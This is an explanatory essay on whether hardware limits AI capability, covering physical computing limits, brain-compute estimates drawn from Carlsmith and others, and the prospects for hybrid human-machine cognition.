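# Hardware limits on AI capability and the prospect of hybrid human-machine cognition

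## The two questions and the units used to answer them

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on chips that perform a finite number of calculations each second, use electricity and give off heat. Since the 1970s, researchers have disagreed about whether facts like these determine how capable AI can become. A separate debate, dating from about 1960, is about whether engineers can join human brains to computers and whether doing so would let people keep up with AI that works alone. Hybrid cognition is thinking done jointly by an electronic system and either a human brain or living neurons.

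### Three meanings of a hardware limit

"Hardware limits AI" can mean three things, and someone who accepts one of them need not accept the others.

- The hardware floor is the least computing power on which a machine could match a human, given the right software. Hardware limits AI in this sense if existing computers lie below the floor, because no program could then make up the difference.
- A hardware bottleneck is a shortage of hardware that sets the present pace of AI progress. It exists if researchers would get further this year with more chips than with more ideas or more data.
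- The hardware ceiling is the most that any machine could do within physical limits, however good its software. It matters in practice if it lies low enough to stop machines somewhere near human ability.

Chess shows how a floor, a bottleneck and a ceiling differ. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with 256 special-purpose chips that together examined 200 million positions a second, according to the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Suppose the only machines available had been too slow for any program to beat Kasparov. They would have been below the floor for championship chess. Faster chips might still have done little for progress that year if programmers did not yet know how to tell a good position from a bad one, in which case hardware would not have been the bottleneck. Physics might also allow machines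 that play far better than any champion, in which case the ceiling would not be low.

Suppose instead that an ordinary desktop computer could run an ideal program, but nobody knew how to write one and the only known method was to search through more moves. Hardware would then be a bottleneck because every improvement would require faster chips, even though the desktop is above the floor and the ceiling is far away. Or suppose that machines already beat every champion, and that programmers improve them each year with better rules for judging positions. Flawless play could still be permanently out of reach if it takes more calculation than any physically possible machine could perform, and the ceiling would then be the only hardware limit.

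The history of computer chess fits the idea of a hardware bottleneck fairly well. Moravec attributes chess programs' rise from beginner to champion to a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. The ideas and the speed came over the same forty years, so we can't tell from the record alone how much each contributed.

*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) argued that computers fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of a million, and that this gap explained the field's disappointing progress. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave different but consistent answers in a single page of criticism, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He held that the computers of the day could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough,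 which puts the floor very low. He allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase, which concedes a possible bottleneck. He also saw no guarantee that the ideas then current would succeed even with a billion times the power.

### Units

Computing work is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of such operations a machine performs each second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 bits, so it performs nearly 10^20 FLOP in a day of uninterrupted work. "Compute", as a noun, means the total amount of computation used. Older authors, including Moravec, counted in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten,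 so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Engineers use bits to measure how much a memory holds and how much a cable, a nerve or a person conveys. A joule is a unit of energy, and a device that draws one watt uses one joule each second.

Better software can stand in for hardware. If a new method reaches the same result with a quarter of the arithmetic, a laboratory that adopts it is as well off as if it had bought four times as many chips. Effective compute captures this:

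effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

A computation of 10^24 FLOP with software four times as efficient as some baseline counts as 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. Software efficiency has no natural zero point, so an effective compute figure is meaningful only relative to a stated baseline.

FLOP/s is a convenient but incomplete measure. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, points out that if a machine cannot store the information it needs, or move it quickly enough, the parts that do arithmetic sit idle. Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large brain simulation, did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strengths of its connections, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step.

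### Training a model and running it

Training produces most current AI systems. A program starts with a large set of adjustable numbers and works through examples or practice games, changing the numbers slightly as it goes to improve its results. The finished set of numbers is the model. Running the model means applying it to a new case.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that recognises what is in a photograph. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A chip that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s would complete that training in roughly three hours and could then classify 100,000 images per second. The gap exists because training consists largely of running the model repeatedly. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, trained on about five million games.

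The hardware floor applies to running a system, not training it. An organisation might own enough chips to run a system as capable as a person but far too few to train one, so a computer that has passed the floor may be of no immediate use. But a system needs to be trained only once. Moravec predicted in 1998 that large computers at a factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would do the learning, and that the manufacturer would copy the results into every robot sold. People cannot copy what they learn in this way, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed out in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) with the example that someone who has learned French cannot download it into a friend.

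### A few facts about the brain

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, a figure that comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion, and that a later study of five elderly women, using the same counting method, gives 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group produced the lower count, still defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). Goriely seems right that the data are limited, but the whole disputed range spans less than a factor of two, while estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude.

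The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. Researchers infer the total. The formula in *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the result because each synapse is shared by two neurons. With 86 billion neurons, 10^14 synapses implies about 2,300 per neuron, and 10^15 implies about 23,000.

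Neurons signal mostly through spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a spike travels down the axon, the long fibre that leads away from the cell. At a synapse, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the voltage of the next neuron. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of this effect as one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of both neurons. Carlsmith lists much that this account leaves out, including chemicals that act on whole groups of neurons, direct electrical connections between cells, and non-neuronal cells called glia that may do more than maintenance. Nobody knows how much of this a machine would have to copy to think as well as a person.

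The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Balasubramanian (2021) notes in *Brain power* that this is a fifth of the body's metabolic load, although the brain is only a fiftieth of the body's weight, and that the computer he was typing on needed 80 watts.

### Where the ideas came from

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) argued for close partnership between people and computers when the computer industry was still small. In 1957 he had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He was the only subject, and he hoped the result was not typical, but it suggested that a machine could take over most of the labour while a person set the goals, asked the questions and judged the answers. Licklider hoped that brains and computers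 would be "coupled together very tightly", but the equipment he asked for was fairly ordinary: computers that many users could share, larger memories, better programming languages, and better means of input and output.

Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He conceded the distant future to machines alone, and cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would be doing significant military thinking by themselves from about 1980. That left perhaps 5 years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

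Moravec argued that hardware limited AI. In a 1976 essay he compared AI to flight, where designers with weak engines struggle over every detail of the wing, and concluded, "With enough power anything will fly." By 1998 he was also arguing from history that AI had stalled for lack of hardware. General computer power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because funding shrank and researchers used cheaper machines. In his account, AI revived when the power available to each program began to double every year.

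In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that Moravec's examples of progress were selective. They came from fields, such as chess and speech recognition, that many researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the constraint there. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the constraint was how much their programs knew, and faster chips would not obviously help with that. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers received enormous computing power overnight, but maintained that under the circumstances at the time "computer power is the pacing factor for AI".

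He then offered a toy model in which a researcher costs as much per year as a workstation, human-level AI needs a million times a workstation's power, and the price of computing halves annually. A thousand researchers with one workstation each would have the necessary power in year 20. Dismissing all but ten and spending the savings on supercomputers would make the hardware ready in year 14. Moravec himself doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error in that time. His doubt rather supports Hanson, because it means that hardware is only one of the inputs even in a model built to express Moravec's intuition.

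Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the two debates. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and argued that amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route to it than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. Kurzweil later linked rapid hardware growth to a forecast that humans would merge with machines. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's processing power by around 2020, and neural implants to improve memory and thinking during the 2020s, though he called processing power "necessary but not sufficient" and thought software more important. The hardware date was too early by his own estimate that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. The chip that Carlsmith priced in 2020 delivered about 10^14 FLOP/s for some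 $10,000, so if a calculation is roughly a FLOP, $1,000 bought about 2,000 times too little processing power.

### Forms of hybrid cognition

Hybrids differ in how directly neurons and electronics exchange signals. From the loosest connection to the closest, they are:

- A person using AI through a screen. Everything passes through the eyes, ears, hands and voice. Vinge's proposals included teams of people and computers in chess tournaments.
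- A person with a brain implant. This is one kind of brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that reads signals from the brain, or sends signals into it, without using muscles or senses. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims. He put the capacity of a link into the optic nerve at about a million bits per second, but only if surgeons could place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.
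- Living neurons on a chip. Here cells grow directly on electrodes and form part of the device. Vinge suggested composite systems in which living tissue would supply functions that engineers did not yet understand well enough to build.

The closest of these connections uses cultured neurons and does not involve a person. Cultured neurons might make a useful component, but success with them would not show that anyone's own thinking can be extended.

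A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a brain at a chosen level of detail. Nothing biological remains in it, so it belongs outside this list. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which only needs to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely make one up, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. A faithful emulation would contain the memory if the person had kept it.

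An emulation is software, so it faces the same floor, bottleneck and ceiling as any other program. For brains the size of a mammal's, Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the speed of connections between processors as the main hardware obstacles, ahead of raw arithmetic, and they consider the lack of biological data more fundamental than either. Emulation is difficult even for the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986, yet the models that Zanichelli and colleagues describe reproduce only specific behaviours.

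### Why the questions belong together

The value of a human-machine hybrid depends on what machines can do alone. Vinge considered a future in which hardware stops improving early. Some researchers in 1992 suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the time might have had ten orders of magnitude less computing power than a brain. If hardware had stopped improving near that level, the brain would have remained the most capable computing device available, and a person with a good connection to a computer might have outperformed any machine.

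If the ceiling is high, the argument reverses. Machines could go far beyond unaided people, and merging becomes a proposal for keeping up, as several of its current advocates describe it. The floor and the bottleneck affect the timing. If existing hardware is sufficient and only software is missing, machines could overtake people quickly, and implants that need decades of surgical development might arrive too late to help.

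A high limit on AI capability also makes it harder to say what the human in a hybrid system would contribute. Licklider had already seen control systems in which people mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" and did not count them as symbiosis.

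## What physics allows: limits on energy, heat and signal speed

The physical limit on computing hardware depends on how much energy a calculation must use, how quickly heat can escape, and how quickly signals can cross the machine. Physicists can calculate these limits without knowing how future computers will work. Almost all the numbers are enormous, and it is hard to tell which would constrain a machine that someone might build.

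### The least energy that erases a bit

Most logic operations lose information. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Processors lose up to one bit per gate per clock cycle, according to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016). In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that losing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy.

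A box that holds a single gas molecule shows where the cost comes from. A partition divides the box in half. The molecule stands for 0 if it is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means leaving the molecule on the left, wherever it began. One way is to pull out the partition and push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. A molecule in a volume v at temperature T exerts a pressure of kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The work needed to halve the full volume V is therefore

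W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The temperature has not changed, so the molecule has the same average energy, and all the work has become heat in the surroundings. At 300 K, about room temperature, that heat is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

A cleverer mechanism would not help, because the laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into the same state. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that the information that leaves the memory has to go somewhere, and if it goes into the random motion of molecules, it is heat.

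Some philosophers of physics have objected that the data in an ordinary computer are not random, because the program and its input determine every bit, so only one of the two merging states ever occurs. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, replies that erasing the data still takes energy. In the box, a molecule that was already on the left spreads into the whole volume when the partition comes out, and the piston has to do work to push it back. Experiments also support Landauer's principle. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) cites one that erased a bit, stored in the position of a microscopic particle in a laser trap, using close to the minimum energy.

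The limit is proportional to temperature, but cooling a computer on Earth does not lower the minimum total energy needed to run it. A refrigerator has to pump the heat out into surroundings at 300 K, and even an ideal one uses exactly as much energy as the colder computer saves. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), a polemical paper about waste heat, makes a similar objection to machines that run at 0.015 K.

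Real switches need more energy than the Landauer limit, because the random jostling of molecules will flip a switch if the energy holding it in position is close to kT. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy. They also report that a logic gate in modern CMOS, the standard transistor technology for chips, uses 10^-16 to 10^-13 joules each time it switches, which is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times the limit.

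### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be recovered from its output and there is no minimum energy it must use. A gate can also compute AND without losing information if it keeps enough of its input. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and running the gate again restores all three.

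Keeping the inputs fills the memory with leftovers, and erasing them would release the heat that keeping the inputs avoided. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, found a way to avoid this in 1973. The machine computes its answer, copies it into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns every leftover bit to its starting value. Bennett says the reversible version need not take much more time or memory than the original, provided it can keep a copy of its input.

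A reversible chip has to run slowly to save energy. In most proposed designs, the energy lost at each step is proportional to the force that drives the machine forward, and it falls to zero only as the speed does. Running the chip at a tenth of its speed would cut the energy per step to about a tenth, but the owner would need ten chips to finish the same work in the same time. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. At those prices, nine extra chips would cost $270,000 and save about $2,700 in electricity.

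Bennett describes an idealised exception, a computer of colliding billiard balls that runs at constant speed and loses no energy, but it works only in complete isolation from outside noise. Ordinary erasure also uses more energy when it is done faster. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) notes that a machine could reach Landauer's limit only by staying in equilibrium throughout, so anything it finishes in a finite time uses more energy than the limit.

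Running a machine more slowly can't eliminate the energy needed to correct errors. Correcting an error means discarding the information about what went wrong, which takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. A machine that makes one error per million operations therefore can't use much less than a millionth of Landauer's limit per operation on average, and the correcting circuits will use energy too. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, warn that the total must also include the energy used to blank memory. A reversible machine can record new data with almost no energy only if it is given memory that is already blank.

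Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that lose considerably less energy than conventional ones. Ho and colleagues left these circuits out of their forecast because using them would require substantially redesigning chips. Landauer's limit caps the energy efficiency of conventional computers, but nobody knows how far a practical reversible machine could exceed that cap.

### The quantum limit on speed

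Quantum mechanics sets a separate limit that depends on the energy a machine contains, whether or not it uses any up. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. It follows that

maximum operations per second = 2E/πħ

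One joule allows about 6 × 10^33 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't change the total rate, because each gate slows down in proportion. Hans Bremermann proposed similar limits earlier, but according to Lloyd, critics objected that he had misinterpreted the quantum relation between energy and time.

Lloyd applied the formula to an "ultimate laptop" that weighs one kilogram, occupies one litre and converts all its mass to energy. It could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 2 × 10^31 bits. It would also be a plasma at several hundred million degrees. Even with one error in every 10^10 operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the Sun's total output.

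He also considered a less extreme machine, which stores one bit on each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter and performs about 10^40 operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* lowers this to 10^39 for operations done one after another.

These bounds matter very little in practice because heat would stop a machine long before it reached them. If Lloyd's less extreme machine erased one bit per operation at room temperature, its one kilogram of material would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the power of all the sunlight reaching Earth. An H100, at 10^15 FLOP/s, is about twenty orders of magnitude below the bound even if each FLOP counts as thousands of simple operations. The bounds still rule out infinite computing power. Dan Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this matters to people who picture AI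 as an all-powerful god but probably not to those who picture it as a technology, even an extremely transformative one.

### Heat and distance in large machines

A machine produces heat throughout its volume and loses it through its surface. Doubling the width of a solid cube of circuitry gives eight times the heat but only four times the surface. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, covers about 8 square centimetres. If engineers thinned a thousand such dies and stacked them into a cube about 3 centimetres wide, each square centimetre of the cube's surface would have to pass about 14,000 watts, more than twice what a square centimetre of the Sun's surface radiates. Coolant channels inside the cube would help, but they would push the circuits farther apart.

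Heat affects memory most. It makes stored data decay faster, so the chip has to refresh the data more often, and every refresh releases more heat. Asterisk magazine's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* names heat as the limiting factor in stacking more layers of memory.

Spreading the parts out solves the heat problem, but signals then take longer to travel between them. An H100 runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one cycle. Light takes about 6,000 cycles to cross a building one kilometre wide, and over 100 million to reach the other side of the Earth. Roberts points out that the typical distance between chips grows with the square root of the floor area, so better cables cannot remove the delay.

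Signal delay limits how often distant parts of a machine can exchange data, but not the total number of operations the machine can perform. A very large machine therefore suits work that divides into many separate pieces, but its size helps little when each step depends on the one before.

Gravity sets the most extreme limit. Roberts calculates that about 10^37 eight-chip AI servers would collapse into a black hole. Together they would weigh several hundred million times as much as the Sun. Money would run out much sooner. If a cluster costs $1 billion and each generation costs ten times as much as the last, the fifth successor would cost the world's entire annual output.

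### Nerves and neurons against wires and transistors

Signals travel much more slowly in brains than in electronics. The fastest human nerve fibres carry spikes at roughly 100 metres per second, and thin fibres without an insulating sheath carry them at about 1 metre per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at around half the speed of light, over a million times faster than in the fastest nerve fibres. In the time a spike takes to cross the brain along those fibres, an electrical signal could travel more than 200 kilometres.

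Transistors and neurons differ even more in switching speed. A transistor switches in about 100 picoseconds, as Ho and colleagues note, which allows ten billion switches per second. Few neurons can fire more than several hundred times a second, and most average far less, so transistors can switch at least ten million times as often.

One spike can act on thousands of synapses, one multiplication takes many transistor switches, and the brain's tens of billions of neurons all work at once, so a chip does not do ten million times as much as a brain. But an electronic system with enough parts could get through a long chain of reasoning much faster than a person. That complicates close partnerships between brains and machines, because nobody can speed up the brain to match.

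### How much room is left in the chips

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the possible effects of advanced AI, have used these limits to estimate how much further AI could progress, in orders of magnitude of effective compute. They describe their paper, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), as a rough research note.

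Their figure for chips starts from Landauer's limit. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and puts out one, so it loses 8 bits. They rounded this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps:

3 × 10^20 erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule

They estimate that existing chips perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule. The ratio is 3 million, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which they round to 6 in their summary.

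The two figures should refer to numbers of the same length, because chips perform more operations per joule on shorter numbers. The ceiling is for 8 bits. The specifications that NVIDIA gives for its B200 chip, that NVIDIA gives for a complete B200 server, and that NVIDIA gives for a 100-megawatt site built with its newer Vera Rubin system imply these efficiencies at full speed:

| Hardware | FLOP per joule, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
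|---|---|---|---|
| B200 chip alone | 2.3 × 10^12 | 4.5 × 10^12 | 9 × 10^12 |
| Server with eight B200 chips | 1.3 × 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Vera Rubin site, 100 megawatts | 1.6 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^13 |

The company also advertises B200 figures twice as high, which count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. In early 2025, 10^13 was right for a bare B200 at 4 bits, or at 8 bits with the skipped work included. Without the skipped work, the 8-bit figure was about half that for the chip and a quarter for the server. These differences hardly affect the conclusion, since the gap is 6.6 orders of magnitude with the Vera Rubin site's 7 × 10^12.

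The assumption of ten erasures per FLOP matters much more. It is based on the operation's inputs and outputs and almost ignores the steps in between. Ho and colleagues started from a real circuit layout for multiplying 4-bit numbers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch during each operation, though they thought the true minimum could be as high as 3,000 switches. Circuit size grows with the square of the number's length, so 8 bits would take at least 120 switches. At their lowest figure of 3 × 10^-20 joules per switch, the ceiling drops to about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per joule, which leaves roughly 4.6 orders of magnitude of headroom. Ten erasures would be enough only if the circuit carried out nearly all its intermediate steps reversibly, and the estimate is meant for machines that don't.

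The energy needed to send data through wires lowers the maximum efficiency further. In current chips, a 16-bit operation uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while sending one bit across the chip uses about 600 and fetching one from external memory about 5,000. This energy goes into charging the wire, and the charge needed per millimetre has barely changed as transistors have shrunk. With wires included, Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the maximum efficiency of CMOS is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits. That is about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five either way.

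Davidson and colleagues accept this figure and count it as the 2 orders of magnitude available from CMOS, the current chip technology. The other 4 or so depend on replacing CMOS. That is physically possible, but this alone is no reason to expect engineers to manage it.

The CMOS ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules, so even if the chips were free, a dollar would buy at most about 10^22 FLOP at 16 bits. An H100 bought at 2023 prices and run at full capacity for five years delivers about 5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, counting both chip and electricity. At that electricity price, computing could therefore become at most about 2,000 times cheaper.

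The ceiling may also be too low, because it counts FLOP and a machine might do the same useful work without any. A "thermodynamic" computer lets random thermal motion drive a physical system towards states that encode the answer. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates the energy needed to recognise one handwritten digit with a network that requires 26,432 multiply-and-add steps. Digital hardware would use about 5 × 10^12 kT and a thermodynamic computer about 10^5 kT. Even a digital machine at the supposed ceiling, Davidson and colleagues' ten erasures per FLOP, would need nearly 4 × 10^5 kT, which is more than the thermodynamic computer would use. The estimate is for one very small network on hardware that nobody had built, and it may not hold for large models.

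### Energy supply and software

More energy would allow more chips to run. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could multiply the energy available to the economy by about 3,000. Together, these increases could give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy, or about 5 orders of magnitude more. Capturing all the energy the Sun emits would add another 9 orders of magnitude, for a total of 14.

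The Earth-based figure is still large. People now use energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts, and 3,000 times that is around a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet. The estimate also covers only energy, not the materials and factories that so many chips would require.

Software accounts for the largest share of the room for improvement on Earth, and that share depends least on physics. Davidson and colleagues assumed that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29 FLOP, against about 10^24 for everything a human brain computes while growing up and learning. If each operation is equally useful in both, software could improve by 5 orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a person. They then added 4 to 12 more, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible way to learn. The resulting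 range of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude spans a factor of 100 million, and its midpoint is 13. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 12. Neither number is derived from a physical law like Landauer's.

Forethought adds potential gains of 12 orders of magnitude from software, 6 from chips and 5 from energy to get 23 on Earth, or 32 with the Sun's whole output. It calls the totals "very rough" and says that diminishing returns or regulation may slow progress long before it reaches the limits. Adding the figures also assumes that the gains are compatible, but the best software might not run on the most efficient hardware.

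The ceiling is distant even without the generous figures. At Ho and colleagues' CMOS efficiency limit, a machine using 20 watts, as the brain does, would perform about 2 × 10^16 8-bit operations per second, close to Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. A 100-megawatt site has five million times that power. Hardware would stop machines near human ability only if the brain did vastly more computing than Kurzweil supposed.

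How much the extra compute would help depends on the problem. A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so a program that examines every line of play needs 35 times the computing power to search one move further ahead. The 6.5 orders of magnitude in Davidson and colleagues' chip estimate would let it search about four moves further, two for each player. All 32 orders of magnitude would add about 21 moves. A program that could tell good moves from bad ones would have far fewer lines to examine, so it could search much further on the same hardware.

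## Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain

Physical limits would hold machines near human ability only if the brain did an enormous amount of computing. Nobody can measure that amount directly, so researchers infer it from the brain's anatomy, its energy supply, and machines that do part of its work. The most thorough attempt is a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for the report and summarises its four methods in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*.

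He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task the brain can, rather than the fewest that would do. In his analogy, someone who wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one existing bridge can count its bricks and conclude that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Each method can therefore set only an upper limit on the minimum computing power needed, and the true minimum could be much lower.

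### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells. The method assumes that what happens inside a cell affects behaviour only through the signals the cell sends to other cells. If so, a program that turned the same incoming signals into the same outgoing signals could replace the cell, even if it left out most of the cell's chemistry.

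Carlsmith starts from the usual 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and thinks an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. Spikes therefore arrive at synapses 10^13 to 10^15 times a second across the whole brain. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival:

- low end: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- high end: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP per spike is enough if each spike adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's voltage. The range extends two orders of magnitude higher to allow for complications.

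The program must also compute when each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, 10^11 neurons need another 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which at most doubles the total. The top of that range is enough for a Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the ion channels that produce a spike. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary. He assumes that learning fits within the same range, partly because many of the changes it involves are slow, but he considers this a significant uncertainty.

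The synaptic estimate depends a good deal on the assumed firing rate. Many earlier estimates used higher rates, and an average of 10 spikes a second would raise the top of the range to 10^18 FLOP/s.

The method could also greatly overestimate the computing power needed. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. Someone who did not know what the chip was for might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, when the true figure is about 10^15. Neurons may be redundant in a similar way, since many are noisy and large groups often vary together. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below his range more convincing than those for going above it.

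### Scaling up from vision

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do, and scales up the computing power needed for that work to the whole brain. Moravec estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations a second. He assumed that it detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in lighting. More recent neural networks that predict the retina's output would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover the roughly one million fibres of the optic nerve.

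The brain is a thousand to a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's retina estimate by this ratio gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain, while scaling up the neural network estimate gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Together, the estimates span eight orders of magnitude, so Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence.

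Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a program that classifies photographs, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, and the program would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match that rate. To extend this figure to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the visual cortex does this kind of work and how much more computing the program would need to do it as well as a person.

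| Estimate | Share of visual cortex used | Share of whole brain | Extra computing needed | Result for whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

He calls these guesses "very made-up", but they suggest that the mechanistic range isn't much too low. Even the high row, which assumes a tiny share of the brain and a thousandfold allowance, is only slightly above 10^17.

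### Energy and communication

The limit method divides the brain's power by the Landauer limit. At body temperature, 20 watts is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each FLOP erases one bit, that is also the maximum number of FLOP/s. This maximum falls to about 10^21 for 8-bit arithmetic, and to about 10^19 for the multiplier circuits that engineers build.

This is not a strict upper bound, because the brain might compute in ways that erase very few bits, but some of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the requirement is far lower. He thinks their better arguments concern how much energy the brain's parts use. Dividing 20 watts among 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals a second gives each arrival at least 2 × 10^-14 joules, about 7 million times the Landauer limit. Unless each arrival does the equivalent of millions of FLOP, the brain operates far below the bound.

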